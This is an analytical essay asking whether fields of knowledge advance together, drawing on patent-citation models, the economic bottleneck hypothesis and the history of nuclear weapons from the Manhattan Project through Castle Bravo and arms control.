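new knowledge in field *i* per year = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × K₁^(βWᵢ₁) × K₂^(βWᵢ₂) × … × K_N^(βWᵢ_N)

The symbols mean the following:

- Kⱼ is the stock of knowledge in field *j*, and there are N fields, including field *i* itself.
- Rᵢ is the research effort in field *i*, which grows at a constant yearly rate λᵢ.
- θᵢ is how productive research in field *i* is, for reasons particular to that field.
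- α is how much effort matters: with 1 per cent more effort, a field produces about α per cent more new knowledge.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of field *i*'s citations that go to field *j*. The shares add up to 1, and they include the citations field *i* makes to itself.
- β is how much existing knowledge matters: if every stock were 1 per cent larger, field *i* would produce about β per cent more new knowledge.

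If β is below 1, the growth rates eventually settle down. A stock can grow at a constant rate only if the yearly additions to it grow at that same rate. The growth rate of the additions comes from the growth of effort and the growth of the stocks, so

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β(Wᵢ₁g₁ + Wᵢ₂g₂ + … + Wᵢ_Ng_N)

where gᵢ is the growth rate of knowledge in field *i*. A field's growth has one part that comes from its own effort and another that comes from the average growth of the fields it draws on, including itself.

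Pichler and colleagues estimated β from growth in patents and got 0.85 over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. These values are high, since the model predicts explosive growth when β is above 1. But β covers all the knowledge a field uses, including its own, so a high β doesn't by itself mean that fields depend much on each other. The estimates could also be too high, because the equation has no term for things that affect all fields in the same year, such as a change in patent law.

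They also calculated whether each field would gain more from extra research of its own or from extra research elsewhere. Using the one-year estimate, they found that only five fields, including multipurpose hand tools and emergency protective circuits, would gain more from research elsewhere. All five rely heavily on a large class that covers medical diagnosis and surgery.

In a test, the model was fitted to patents up to 2002, and its forecasts of each field's patents from 2003 to 2017 were compared with standard forecasts, which use only the field's own past. When the model was given the actual later growth of each field's neighbours, its average error was smaller by 28 per cent of the true number of patents. For example, a forecast that had been wrong by 60 per cent would be wrong by 32 per cent. Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2002, because they use later data. When the model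 had only data from before 2003, the average gain was still about 20 per cent, though the forecasts improved for only 63 per cent of fields.

### Does the leader still pull away?

Pichler and colleagues illustrate their model with two fields. Research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in one (the follower) and by 5 per cent in the other (the leader). Both α and β are 0.5.

With no links, each field draws only on itself, and the equation becomes g = 0.5λ + 0.5g, so g = λ. Knowledge then grows by 2 per cent a year in the follower and 5 per cent in the leader.

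Now suppose each field draws half its knowledge from itself and half from the other:

- follower: g₁ = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × (0.5g₁ + 0.5g₂)
- leader: g₂ = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × (0.5g₁ + 0.5g₂)

Adding the two lines gives g₁ + g₂ = 3.5% + 0.5(g₁ + g₂), so the two growth rates add up to 7 per cent. Putting that total back into each line gives 2.75 per cent for the follower and 4.25 per cent for the leader. The links halve the difference between the two rates, from 3 percentage points to 1.5.

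But any constant difference in growth rates compounds. If the fields start with equal stocks of knowledge and grow continuously, the leader's stock after *t* years is e^((g₂ − g₁)t) times the follower's. The links slow this separation but don't stop it. After 50 years, the leader has 2.1 times as much knowledge as the follower with links, and 4.5 times as much without them.

The same arithmetic applies to a booming field whose effort grows by 50 per cent a year, and to fields that draw 90 per cent of their knowledge from their own work.

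| Leader's effort growth | Share each field draws from itself | Follower's growth | Leader's growth | Lead after 10 years | Lead after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% (no links) | 2% | 5% | 1.35 times | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 90% | 2.25% | 4.75% | 1.28 times | 3.5 times |
| 5% | 50% | 2.75% | 4.25% | 1.16 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 100% (no links) | 2% | 50% | 122 times | 26 billion times |
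| 50% | 90% | 6% | 46% | 55 times | 490 million times |
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 38% | 11 times | 160,000 times |

The fifty-year figures for the boom aren't realistic, because effort would have to multiply about 70 billion times, which no society could pay for. Over ten years, effort would multiply roughly 150 times, which is possible for a field that starts small. Even with strong links, the leader would then have 11 times as much knowledge as the follower. The ten-year figures assume that growth rates have already settled, which in reality would take some time after the boom began.

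With half-and-half links, the boom also raises the follower's growth from 2.75 to 14 per cent a year, although the follower puts in no extra effort. So a leading field can speed up its neighbours while its lead over them keeps growing.

The higher values of β found in the patent data make both fields grow much faster but don't close the gap between them. With β at 0.9 and half of each field's knowledge coming from the other, the fields in the original example grow by 16.75 and 18.25 per cent a year. The difference is still 1.5 points, so the lead after 50 years is still 2.1 times. Existing knowledge gives both fields the same boost, so only the difference in effort separates them. If each field draws 90 per cent from itself, the higher β raises the lead from 3.5 times to about 15. That is still far less than the lead with no links at all, which would be about 1,800 times.

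In the model, a field can also keep growing after its neighbour stops completely. If everyone abandons research in the follower in the original example with half-and-half links, the leader's growth falls from 4.25 to about 3.3 per cent a year and can stay there indefinitely. The leader keeps combining the follower's old discoveries with its own new ones, which was one of the possible weaknesses in the reassuring argument.

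This result depends on the equation multiplying the stocks of knowledge together, which means that more knowledge in one field can always make up for a lack of new knowledge in another. But a phone maker who needs a better battery can't make up for the old one with better software forever. If a field needs something that only a slower field can supply, the slower field is a bottleneck, and uneven progress holds back growth more than the equation predicts.

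Estimates of how quickly technologies improve also suggest that linked fields can advance at very different rates. According to MIT News, researchers divided the US patent system into 1,757 technologies and estimated that their performance improves by between 2 per cent a year, for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal, and 216 per cent a year. If fields depended on each other tightly, their rates should be much closer together. However, the researchers inferred these rates from how central each technology's patents are in the citation network, rather than measuring each one's performance directly.

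### What patents leave out

A patent count is a rough measure of knowledge. Patents in a field can double because firms have become more willing to sue each other, and researchers can learn a great deal that nobody patents. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues point out that citations are also imperfect, because citing habits differ between fields and have changed over time, patent examiners differ, and applicants sometimes omit or add citations for strategic reasons. When they measured links by comparing the patents' wording, fields seemed to affect each other more than citations suggested. So the citation studies may understate how closely fields are linked, which would strengthen the reassuring argument.

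Pichler and colleagues also hold the links fixed when they calculate long-run growth. This seems reasonable for ordinary progress, since Acemoglu and colleagues found that the pattern of citations between fields in one decade had a correlation above 0.9 with the pattern in the next decade, and above 0.8 with the one after that. But Pichler and colleagues fix the list of fields as well, which they acknowledge leaves out the emergence of breakthrough technologies. A new field may be linked to others in ways nobody has seen before, and there is no past data from which to estimate those links.

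The most serious limitation of patents for judging danger is that they contain very little knowledge of harm. Haagen-Smit could not have patented his discovery that exhaust gases were causing smog in Los Angeles, although an engineer can patent a device that cleans those gases. Nearly all the fields in these studies are ways of making or doing things, so patent records can't show whether toxicologists and epidemiologists are keeping up.

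## Does uneven progress stall itself?

The patent model of linked fields has no bottlenecks, but real industries may. According to the bottleneck hypothesis, an industry needs all its inputs to improve together, so rapid progress in a few of them won't help it much, and uneven progress may limit itself. If the hypothesis is true, it supports the reassuring argument better than anything in the patent records does.

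### Waiting for the battery

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) proposed the hypothesis in *Bottlenecks* to explain why productivity in the United States has hardly grown since the mid-2000s despite a rise in patenting. The US Patent Office granted 99,000 patents in 1990 and 208,000 in 2010, and computing and electronics accounted for most of the increase. In many other rich countries, productivity has grown even less.

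Their main example is the battery. Engineers kept improving engine software and safety sensors, but they couldn't build a good electric car around lead-acid batteries, which stored little energy, charged slowly and wore out quickly. Better nickel-based batteries made the Toyota Prius possible in 1997, though its petrol engine still provided most of the power. Mass-produced cars that ran on electricity alone depended on lithium-ion batteries, which chemists invented in 1973 and refined in the 1980s. Batteries became a bottleneck because the technologies around them had improved.

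### Measuring the drag

To test the idea, the three economists needed a measure of progress that covers every industry. They used total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of inputs. Its growth is output growth minus the average growth in inputs such as machinery, labour, energy and materials, with each input weighted by its share of the industry's costs. If a valve maker produces 10 per cent more valves while using 6 per cent more of every input, its total factor productivity has grown by about 4 per cent.

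They then estimated an equation of this form:

industry's productivity growth = *a* × (average growth of its suppliers) + *b* × (variance of its suppliers' growth) + other factors

The variance measures how uneven the suppliers' growth is. It is the average squared difference between each supplier's growth and the average, with suppliers weighted by how much the industry spends on them. If the hypothesis is right, *b* should be negative. Of two industries whose suppliers improve equally fast on average, the one whose suppliers improve less evenly should then grow more slowly.

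Acemoglu and colleagues applied this to 462 US manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. In their basic estimate, *a* was 0.81 and *b* was −0.74. Suppose an industry divides its spending equally between two suppliers. If both suppliers' productivity grows by 20 per cent in five years, they add about 16 per cent to the industry's productivity. If one supplier's productivity grows by 40 per cent and the other's does not grow, the average is still 20 per cent, but the variance is 0.04, and the suppliers add only about 13 per cent.

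In their preferred version, doubling the variance goes with about 0.9 percentage points less growth. That is a lot, since productivity in the average manufacturing industry grew by 1.8 per cent in five years.

Growth also became more uneven. Its variance across manufacturing industries was about three times as high in the 2000s as before the mid-1970s, largely because computers and electronics grew much faster than the rest. The estimates imply that manufacturing productivity growth in 1997–2007 would have been 6.5 per cent instead of 3.3 if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level. Acemoglu and colleagues call these magnitudes "suggestive but far from definitive".

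### Could something else explain it?

An oil shock might both slow an industry and make its suppliers' growth more uneven. Or the industry's struggles might cause the unevenness, if it stops ordering from some of its suppliers and they stagnate.

To rule out a shared American cause, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted the growth of American suppliers from the growth of the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. A purely American disturbance shouldn't affect those countries much. The estimate of *b* hardly changed. But the European figures were rather weak predictors of the American ones, and this test might not rule out a worldwide disturbance such as an oil shock.

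If slow industries made their suppliers uneven, slow growth in an industry should be followed by greater unevenness among its suppliers over the next five years. They also looked for this pattern and found no sign of it.

In another check, industries also tended to grow more slowly when their customers grew at uneven rates. In some versions, this remained true after the economists allowed for unevenness among suppliers. The hypothesis is about suppliers, so part of the pattern may have a different cause. But many industries sell to the same industries they buy from, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

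The same pattern appeared in patents, where the fields that a field cites take the place of suppliers. But when Acemoglu and colleagues left out the section of the patent system that includes computing, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero. In the productivity data, the effect remained without computers and electronics, but the estimate was much less certain. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one industry's boom, as it did in the earlier patent research.

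### A contrary result

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, repeated the analysis with higher-quality data that divide the economy into fewer, broader industries. They found instead that uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth.

Fernald and Piga also object to the original data, which look very different from other productivity datasets. As a result, the bottleneck study does not explain the main turning points in American productivity growth, which slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. When Fernald and Piga corrected some anomalies in the data, the bottleneck effect became stronger, but they hesitate to give such unusual data much weight. They call the idea that unbalanced innovation does harm "an intriguing conjecture" rather than a proven fact.

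Broad industry categories could hide real bottlenecks. If statisticians put a fast chip maker and a slow connector maker in one category called electronics, the imbalance between them disappears from the data. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because Acemoglu and colleagues also found their effect in nine-country data with only 30 industry categories.

Fernald and Piga's result makes economic sense too, because an industry can sometimes redesign its products around its best input, as camera makers did when they replaced film with electronic sensors. Growth also sped up in the mid-1990s, when computing was pulling further ahead of other industries, which fits the bottleneck hypothesis poorly. So we don't yet know whether uneven progress slows an economy at all, and the reassuring argument shouldn't depend heavily on the idea that it does.

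### Who has to wait?

Even if the hypothesis is right, the industry that slows down is the one that buys uneven inputs. The fast supplier slows down only if one of its own inputs lags. Acemoglu and colleagues consider surgical instruments and industrial valves among the industries most held back by uneven suppliers, but a chip maker can keep improving its chips even if valve makers can't make full use of them. The variance rose so much because computing kept getting further ahead for decades.

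How much a leader can still help its customers depends on how badly they need the slower inputs. Suppose an industry relies equally on two suppliers, and we score the quality of each one's technology. The table shows the industry's own score under three possible rules.

| Suppliers' scores | Good substitutes | Poor substitutes | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 and 16 | 9 | 6.4 | 4 |
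| 4 and 100 | 36 | 7.7 | 4 |
| 4 and 1,000 | 283 | 8.0 | 4 |

The first rule averages the square roots of the two scores and squares the result. The second takes the harmonic mean, and the third takes the lower score. Under all three, suppliers scoring 4 and 16 give the industry a lower score than two suppliers scoring 10, even though the average is the same. If only the leader improves, the industry's score can rise without limit under the first rule but can never get past 8 under the second.

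The reassuring argument holds only if something like the second or third rule is true. We can't tell from the estimates which rule is closest to the truth, because they only test whether unevenness hurts, and it hurts under all the rules.

The estimates are also unreliable for very fast fields, which matter most here. Taken literally, they imply that once a supplier's productivity has grown about 54 percentage points more than the average supplier's over five years, any further improvement harms its customers. But in the theory behind the equation, a better supplier always helps. The equation is an approximation that works for moderate differences in growth, so it is of little use for a field that is advancing much faster than all the others.

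### Electricity

Progress can also stall because the people using a technology have to reorganise their work. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compares the disappointing economic effects of computers with the early history of electric power. According to History News Network's *Paul David*, electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but there was still little evidence in 1900 that electricity was making businesses more efficient. Bet On It's *Computers, Growth, and Google* dates the first visible effect on American productivity statistics to the 1920s at the earliest, more than fifty years after Werner von Siemens invented the dynamo in 1866.

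Much of this delay came from the layout of existing factories. A single steam engine drove a whole production line through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, but this often made sense only when they needed a new factory anyway.

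Electricity could kill people long before it made factories efficient. The efficiency gains required redesigning factories, but a live wire was already as deadly in 1881 as the same wire would have been in 1925. Someone who judged electricity's power by productivity statistics in 1900 would have thought that very little had happened.

### From productivity to danger

Total factor productivity reflects how cheaply an industry makes all its products, but a catastrophe might need only one working product, however expensive, if someone is willing to pay for it.

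Missiles are a good example of a dangerous technology that worked despite uneven progress among its suppliers. The 2023 draft of *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson) lists guided missiles and space vehicles among the ten industries most exposed to such unevenness, both in 1997–2002 and in 2002–07. The United States had plenty of working missiles in those years. If the hypothesis is right, they cost more than they would have with more even progress, but the higher cost did not make them less dangerous to people living near a target.

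The extra cost may also be fairly small. In the example with two suppliers, uneven progress lowered the industry's productivity by about 3 per cent, so it would need to spend about 3 per cent more to produce the same amount. If the same loss occurred in each of the six five-year periods, the extra cost would reach about 20 per cent. A government that badly wanted a weapon would probably pay that, although the same increase could ruin a valve maker in a competitive market.

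Bottlenecks give more protection when the danger comes from wide use. Los Angeles had a smog problem because it had so many cars. If slow progress in steel or rubber had kept cars expensive, fewer people would have driven, and chemists would have had longer to find out what exhaust gases do. Similarly, a bottleneck that raises the cost of each weapon matters a great deal to an army that needs a hundred thousand cheap ones.

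Bottlenecks also protect us when a dangerous product needs a part that nobody can make at any price. In 1970, nobody could have built an electric airliner, however much they spent, because batteries were much too heavy. This kind of bottleneck can hold back even a rich and determined government, but only until someone invents the missing part or finds a way to do without it.

Slow progress in other industries offers much less protection against something that people need to make only once. A laboratory that redesigned a microbe to spread from person to person would not need cheap mass production, because the microbe would copy itself. If the laboratory could already buy the equipment and materials it needed, slow progress elsewhere wouldn't hinder it.

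A bottleneck can even make a danger more sudden, because gains in the other inputs may all take effect when the missing one arrives, as the gains in aeroplanes' speed did once they had the range to cross the Atlantic. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar, "perhaps even rash" prediction that overall productivity should take off rapidly if the lagging industries start to improve faster. They also point out that lithium-ion batteries led to many unforeseen inventions, including the drones that people now use to inspect buildings and forecast the weather. Armies use drones too. People could have used the years spent waiting for a better battery to prepare for such drones, but only if someone had foreseen them.

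It isn't clear how long such waits tend to last. A shortage makes the missing input more valuable, which should attract researchers to it, but high profits in the leading field may attract them there instead. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether markets tend to clear bottlenecks or make them worse.

Uneven progress may also slow protection more than it slows the danger, because protection usually has to work on a large scale. One infected traveller can start an epidemic, but stopping it may take millions of tests and vaccine doses at prices that health services can afford. The draft lists makers of substances for medical tests among the industries most exposed to uneven suppliers in 2002–07. If bottlenecks raise the cost of those tests, it becomes harder to find out who is infected, while the microbe spreads unhindered by the bottlenecks.

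## What do nuclear weapons show?

In 1939, nobody had produced the materials for an atomic bomb in useful amounts, and the factories to make them did not exist. Six years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. This is the hardest case for the argument that a field cannot advance until neighbouring fields do. Even Bhidé, who thinks important technologies develop gradually, treats it as an exception.

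### From fission to Trinity

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei split roughly in half when bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that this process, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. Fission also released neutrons, so physicists soon asked whether those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction.

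Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, describes what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb |
| February 1940 | The US government spends its first $6,000 on uranium research |
| July 1941 | A British committee reports that a bomb is feasible in about two years |
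| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| September 1944 | The first large plutonium reactor starts up at Hanford, Washington |
| 16 July 1945 | The first atomic bomb explodes in the Trinity test in New Mexico |

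The sequence took six years and seven months, and nearly all the money was spent in the last three years. By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project had cost about $2.2 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of what the American economy produced in 1945. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, making it comparable in size to the American car industry. Its site in Tennessee used one-seventh of the country's electricity.

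### Buying the missing inputs

The physicists needed a great deal from other fields:

- **Chemistry.** One route to a bomb used plutonium, an element that Glenn Seaborg identified only in February 1941. By August 1942, his team had produced a sample just large enough to weigh. The plant that extracted plutonium had to work on about a billion times the scale of the laboratory experiment.
- **Metallurgy.** Plutonium is extremely toxic and takes different forms at different temperatures. Metallurgists worked out how to process it just before it began to arrive in quantity in May 1945.
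- **Explosives.** The plutonium bomb depended on an unfamiliar use of conventional explosives. Early tests went badly, and in July 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, to concentrate on the problem.
- **Computation.** *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) traces the project's first organised computing effort to Berkeley in the spring of 1942. The physicist Robert Serber recruited two people who had been calculating orbits in magnetic fields for a uranium separation project, and asked them to work on how neutrons spread through a mass of material.

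General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought time was worth more than money, so he paid for several uncertain methods at once instead of waiting for these fields to advance at their own pace. In 1942, the project was considering four ways of producing material for a bomb. One, the centrifuge, kept breaking down, and Groves's committee dropped it. By early 1945, engineers were combining three imperfect methods of enriching uranium, with some plants supplying partly enriched material to others.

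Groves also overlapped steps that engineers would normally do one after another. One day before Fermi's experiment showed that a chain reaction was possible, he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium plants. When there wasn't enough copper for the magnets in one uranium plant, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

Haste caused problems. The magnets in that plant shorted out because rust and sediment had got into the cooling oil, and its first four production units did not run together until four months after they were due. The first Hanford reactor shut down within two days of starting because the reaction was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons. The reactor could still be made to work because DuPont's engineers had built in spare capacity, despite objections from some scientists who thought them too cautious.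 It delivered its first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day 1944.

Even so, the project finished almost on time. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The Trinity test took place on July 16, 1945. Earlier in 1942, Bush had hoped for a bomb in 1944, so the missing inputs delayed the project by at most about a year and a half.

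Dependence on other fields mattered more in other countries. British physicists made some of the most important early calculations, but Britain could not afford a full programme while it was fighting for survival. Japan ran short of materials. Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission, was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The need for so many inputs therefore limited which countries could build the bomb first, but it did not stop a rich country determined to have one.

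### What the physicists foresaw

Nuclear weapons developed quickly, but the rest of knowledge lagged behind them less than one might expect. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. In 1939, he helped Einstein draft a letter warning Roosevelt that a single bomb might destroy an entire port.

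Other leading physicists were sceptical. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had first transformed one element into another, dismissed talk of harnessing the atom's energy as "moonshine". In 1939, Fermi still thought an atomic bomb was unlikely. Anyone who had polled experts in the 1930s would probably have concluded there was nothing to prepare for.

Political foresight was also good. In September 1944, Bush and his colleague James Conant predicted that another country would catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, and warned of an arms race unless governments agreed on international controls. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

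But the scientists had barely had time to check the physics they were using. Most of the theoretical breakthroughs were less than 25 years old. According to Gosling, new findings came faster than physicists could absorb them, and laboratory experiments had yet to confirm many fundamental concepts.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

The most alarming possibility was that a bomb would start a nuclear reaction in the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy if they collide violently enough. If a bomb heated some air so much that its nuclei fused and heated the surrounding air, the reaction might spread around the world and kill everyone.

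The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this in a 1946 report. Their argument is similar to the reason a damp log won't burn. A fire spreads only if each newly heated part produces energy faster than it loses it. In extremely hot air, electrons lose energy by giving off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. For the burning to spread, nuclear reactions would have to replace that energy quickly enough.

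Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react together at such temperatures. So the three physicists assumed that the nuclei react about as readily as their size would allow, and made similarly pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small at the highest temperatures, but reaching those would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned. In such a large volume of hot air, the radiation would also collide with electrons and carry away still more of their energy.

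Their report left open a distant possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through radioactive contamination and shock to the ground.

This report came a year after Trinity, but physicists had already considered the danger. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they knew before the test that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), an official history, makes the weaker claim that Los Alamos scientists dismissed the possibility as extremely remote.

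It is much less clear what risk they would have accepted. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's work in Chicago. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, even ignoring future generations.

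Kent doubts that any real calculation produced this number, since the 1946 report contains no probability. In 2000, Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, said through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If Bethe was right, the physics was sound, but one of the project's leaders misunderstood or misreported the risk it implied. No outsider could have corrected him at the time, because the project was secret.

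The episode still counts in favour of the reassuring argument. Physicists thought of the worst outcome, studied it and got the answer right. They could do so because this danger followed from the same nuclear physics they were using to build the bomb.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), its designers planned for an explosion equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons). The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

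The error was in predicting how the fuel would behave. It contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected the heavier one, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. Instead, it took part in the reactions and greatly increased the yield. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes the scientists as shocked. Fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air, contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

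These designers knew nuclear physics as well as the people who had studied the atmosphere. One difference is that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked whether something could happen even under the worst assumptions, whereas a bomb designer has to predict what will happen. An overlooked reaction can ruin that prediction. A safety case that depends on a best estimate is much weaker than one that holds under pessimistic assumptions.

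Bravo was one of several tests whose yields were badly mispredicted. According to Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle*, two other devices in the same series exploded with more than twice their predicted yields, while another fell well short. The error at Trinity was proportionally larger. In the spring of 1945, Bethe's group expected around 5,000 tons of TNT, but the official histories put the result at 18,600 or 21,000 tons, about four times as much.

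The Trinity test exceeded its predicted yield by about 15,000 tons of TNT, while the Bravo test exceeded its prediction by 9 million tons, equivalent to about 600 Hiroshima bombs. If understanding improves more slowly than power, the absolute size of errors increases, so a mistake can do far more harm even if predictions become more accurate in percentage terms.

### Fallout and smoke

The scientists had more trouble predicting the effects of radiation than those of the blast. The Manhattan Project studied radiation hazards, and Compton set up a health division in July 1942. Before Trinity, the Army mapped the people living within 40 miles of the test site and prepared to evacuate them. But according to Fehner and Gosling, the survey missed several ranch families, who were exposed to significant radiation, and livestock suffered burns and bleeding. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical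 officer, reported that the dust had been potentially very dangerous over an area about 90 miles long and 30 miles wide. He recommended that no one live within 150 miles of future test sites.

The next year, an underwater test at Bikini left far more radioactivity on a fleet of empty ships than the scientists had predicted. Warren persuaded the Navy to stop trying to clean the ships because its crews were receiving too much radiation, and the government cancelled a third test. By March 1947, scientists were also studying radiation on a global scale. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air.

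So officials had two warnings about fallout before the Bravo test. Bravo exposed many more people because the bomb was much larger, but the kind of harm it caused them was already known.

Scientists took much longer to recognise what may be the greatest danger of nuclear war. In the early 1980s, several groups argued that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. Scientists still disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be, since it depends on how much would burn and how high the soot would rise. By the time anyone studied the effect seriously, governments had been planning for nuclear war for more than 35 years and had built tens of thousands of warheads.

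Bomb designers had little reason to discover the effects of smoke from fires started by a bomb. They needed nuclear physics to predict whether a bomb would explode, but predicting these effects required fire research, atmospheric chemistry and climate science. The knowledge gap was much wider for harms that depended on other sciences than for harms close to the project's own physics.

### Control came late

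People proposed international control of atomic weapons before any existed. In July 1944, scientists in Chicago recommended an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict. That September, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, rejected the physicist Niels Bohr's advice to share atomic knowledge openly.

Secrecy also kept most political institutions out of the decisions, which helped the technology advance quickly but delayed the work of governing it. Gosling considers this exclusion an overwhelming advantage for the project, since Groves could act with little regard for normal peacetime politics. Harry Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president and less than three months before Trinity.

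Once the secret was out, control at home came quickly. In August 1946, Truman signed a law that transferred the American programme from the Army to a civilian commission. International control took much longer:

| Date | Step | Time since Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposes international control of atomic energy | 8 months |
| June 1946 | The United States presents a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations | 11 months |
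| August 1963 | The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests except underground | 18 years |
| July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, opens for signature | 23 years |
| March 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes into force | Nearly 25 years |

Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities and inspected the rest. The United States would have given up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect, and no country could have used its UN veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union, which was developing its own bomb, wanted a ban on the bomb first and insisted on keeping its veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

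Each side already understood what the other could do with an atomic bomb. They failed to agree because neither trusted the other enough to go first. Their failure illustrates Parson's distinction between knowing how to respond to a risk and having the political capacity to do it.

The delay mattered because nuclear weapons were not yet a catastrophic risk in 1945. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year, and the one dropped on Nagasaki killed about 70,000 by January 1946. But conventional firebombing had killed nearly 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night, and the United States had only a handful of atomic bombs. Killing hundreds of millions of people became possible later, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, large arsenals and long-range missiles.

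In the late 1940s, therefore, people understood much of the danger and could still have limited it fairly easily. The Collingridge dilemma makes such periods especially valuable. The rapid development of the bomb was over by August 1945, and the catastrophic risk grew during the slower build-up that followed, while governments failed to agree on how to stop it.

The treaties of the 1960s did some good. Public anger about fallout from the Castle tests helped bring about the test ban, which greatly reduced fallout but let the arms race continue through underground testing. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although we can't tell how much of this is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty did not cap the arsenals of the countries that already had the bomb.

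### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live American missile warning system, and computer screens at command centres showed a large Soviet attack on the United States. Missile crews went on alert and fighter planes took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

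It's hard to say how close this came to war. The officers checked independent sensors, and as far as is known nobody asked the president to decide whether to retaliate. In that sense the safeguards worked. But they had to work quickly, because a missile could arrive from the Soviet Union in about half an hour, while a bomber would have taken many hours.

A fault in the computers and procedures used to control the weapons caused this alarm, not ignorance about nuclear explosions. The weapons themselves worked as their designers intended. Neither the Partial Test Ban nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have prevented the alarm.

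### Does the bomb really break the rule?

Defenders of the reassuring argument can reply that the bomb depended on decades of work by physicists and chemists in many countries. Nobody could have built one in 1900, however much they spent, because nobody had discovered the neutron or fission. This supports the claim that innovations recombine earlier ones. It also shows that missing knowledge can make a technology impossible for a long time.

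But the argument also depends on no field getting far ahead of the others once that groundwork exists, and the bomb is strong evidence against this. The Manhattan Project used earlier discoveries and paid for most of what was missing. Until fission was discovered, many of the best physicists expected no practical use of atomic energy, so the decades of preparation also gave the public little warning.

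Another reply is that wartime funding was exceptional. This is true, and a good reason not to expect most technologies to advance this fast. The bomb was an enormous jump in explosive energy per weight partly because its development received so much money and talent so quickly, which very few technologies ever do.

Still, a limit that enough money can remove gives little protection against a weapon that governments badly want. The United States launched the project largely because it feared a German bomb, and the mistaken belief that Germany was a close rival was enough to drive it. The German programme had foundered by mid-1942, but the Allies found this out only late in the war.

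*The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts how Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet bomb project after the Potsdam Conference of 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, helped the Soviet scientists by passing them secret information. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964, though none of them was fighting a world war at the time. Once one country had shown that a bomb was possible, others could build their own without an emergency on the scale of 1942.

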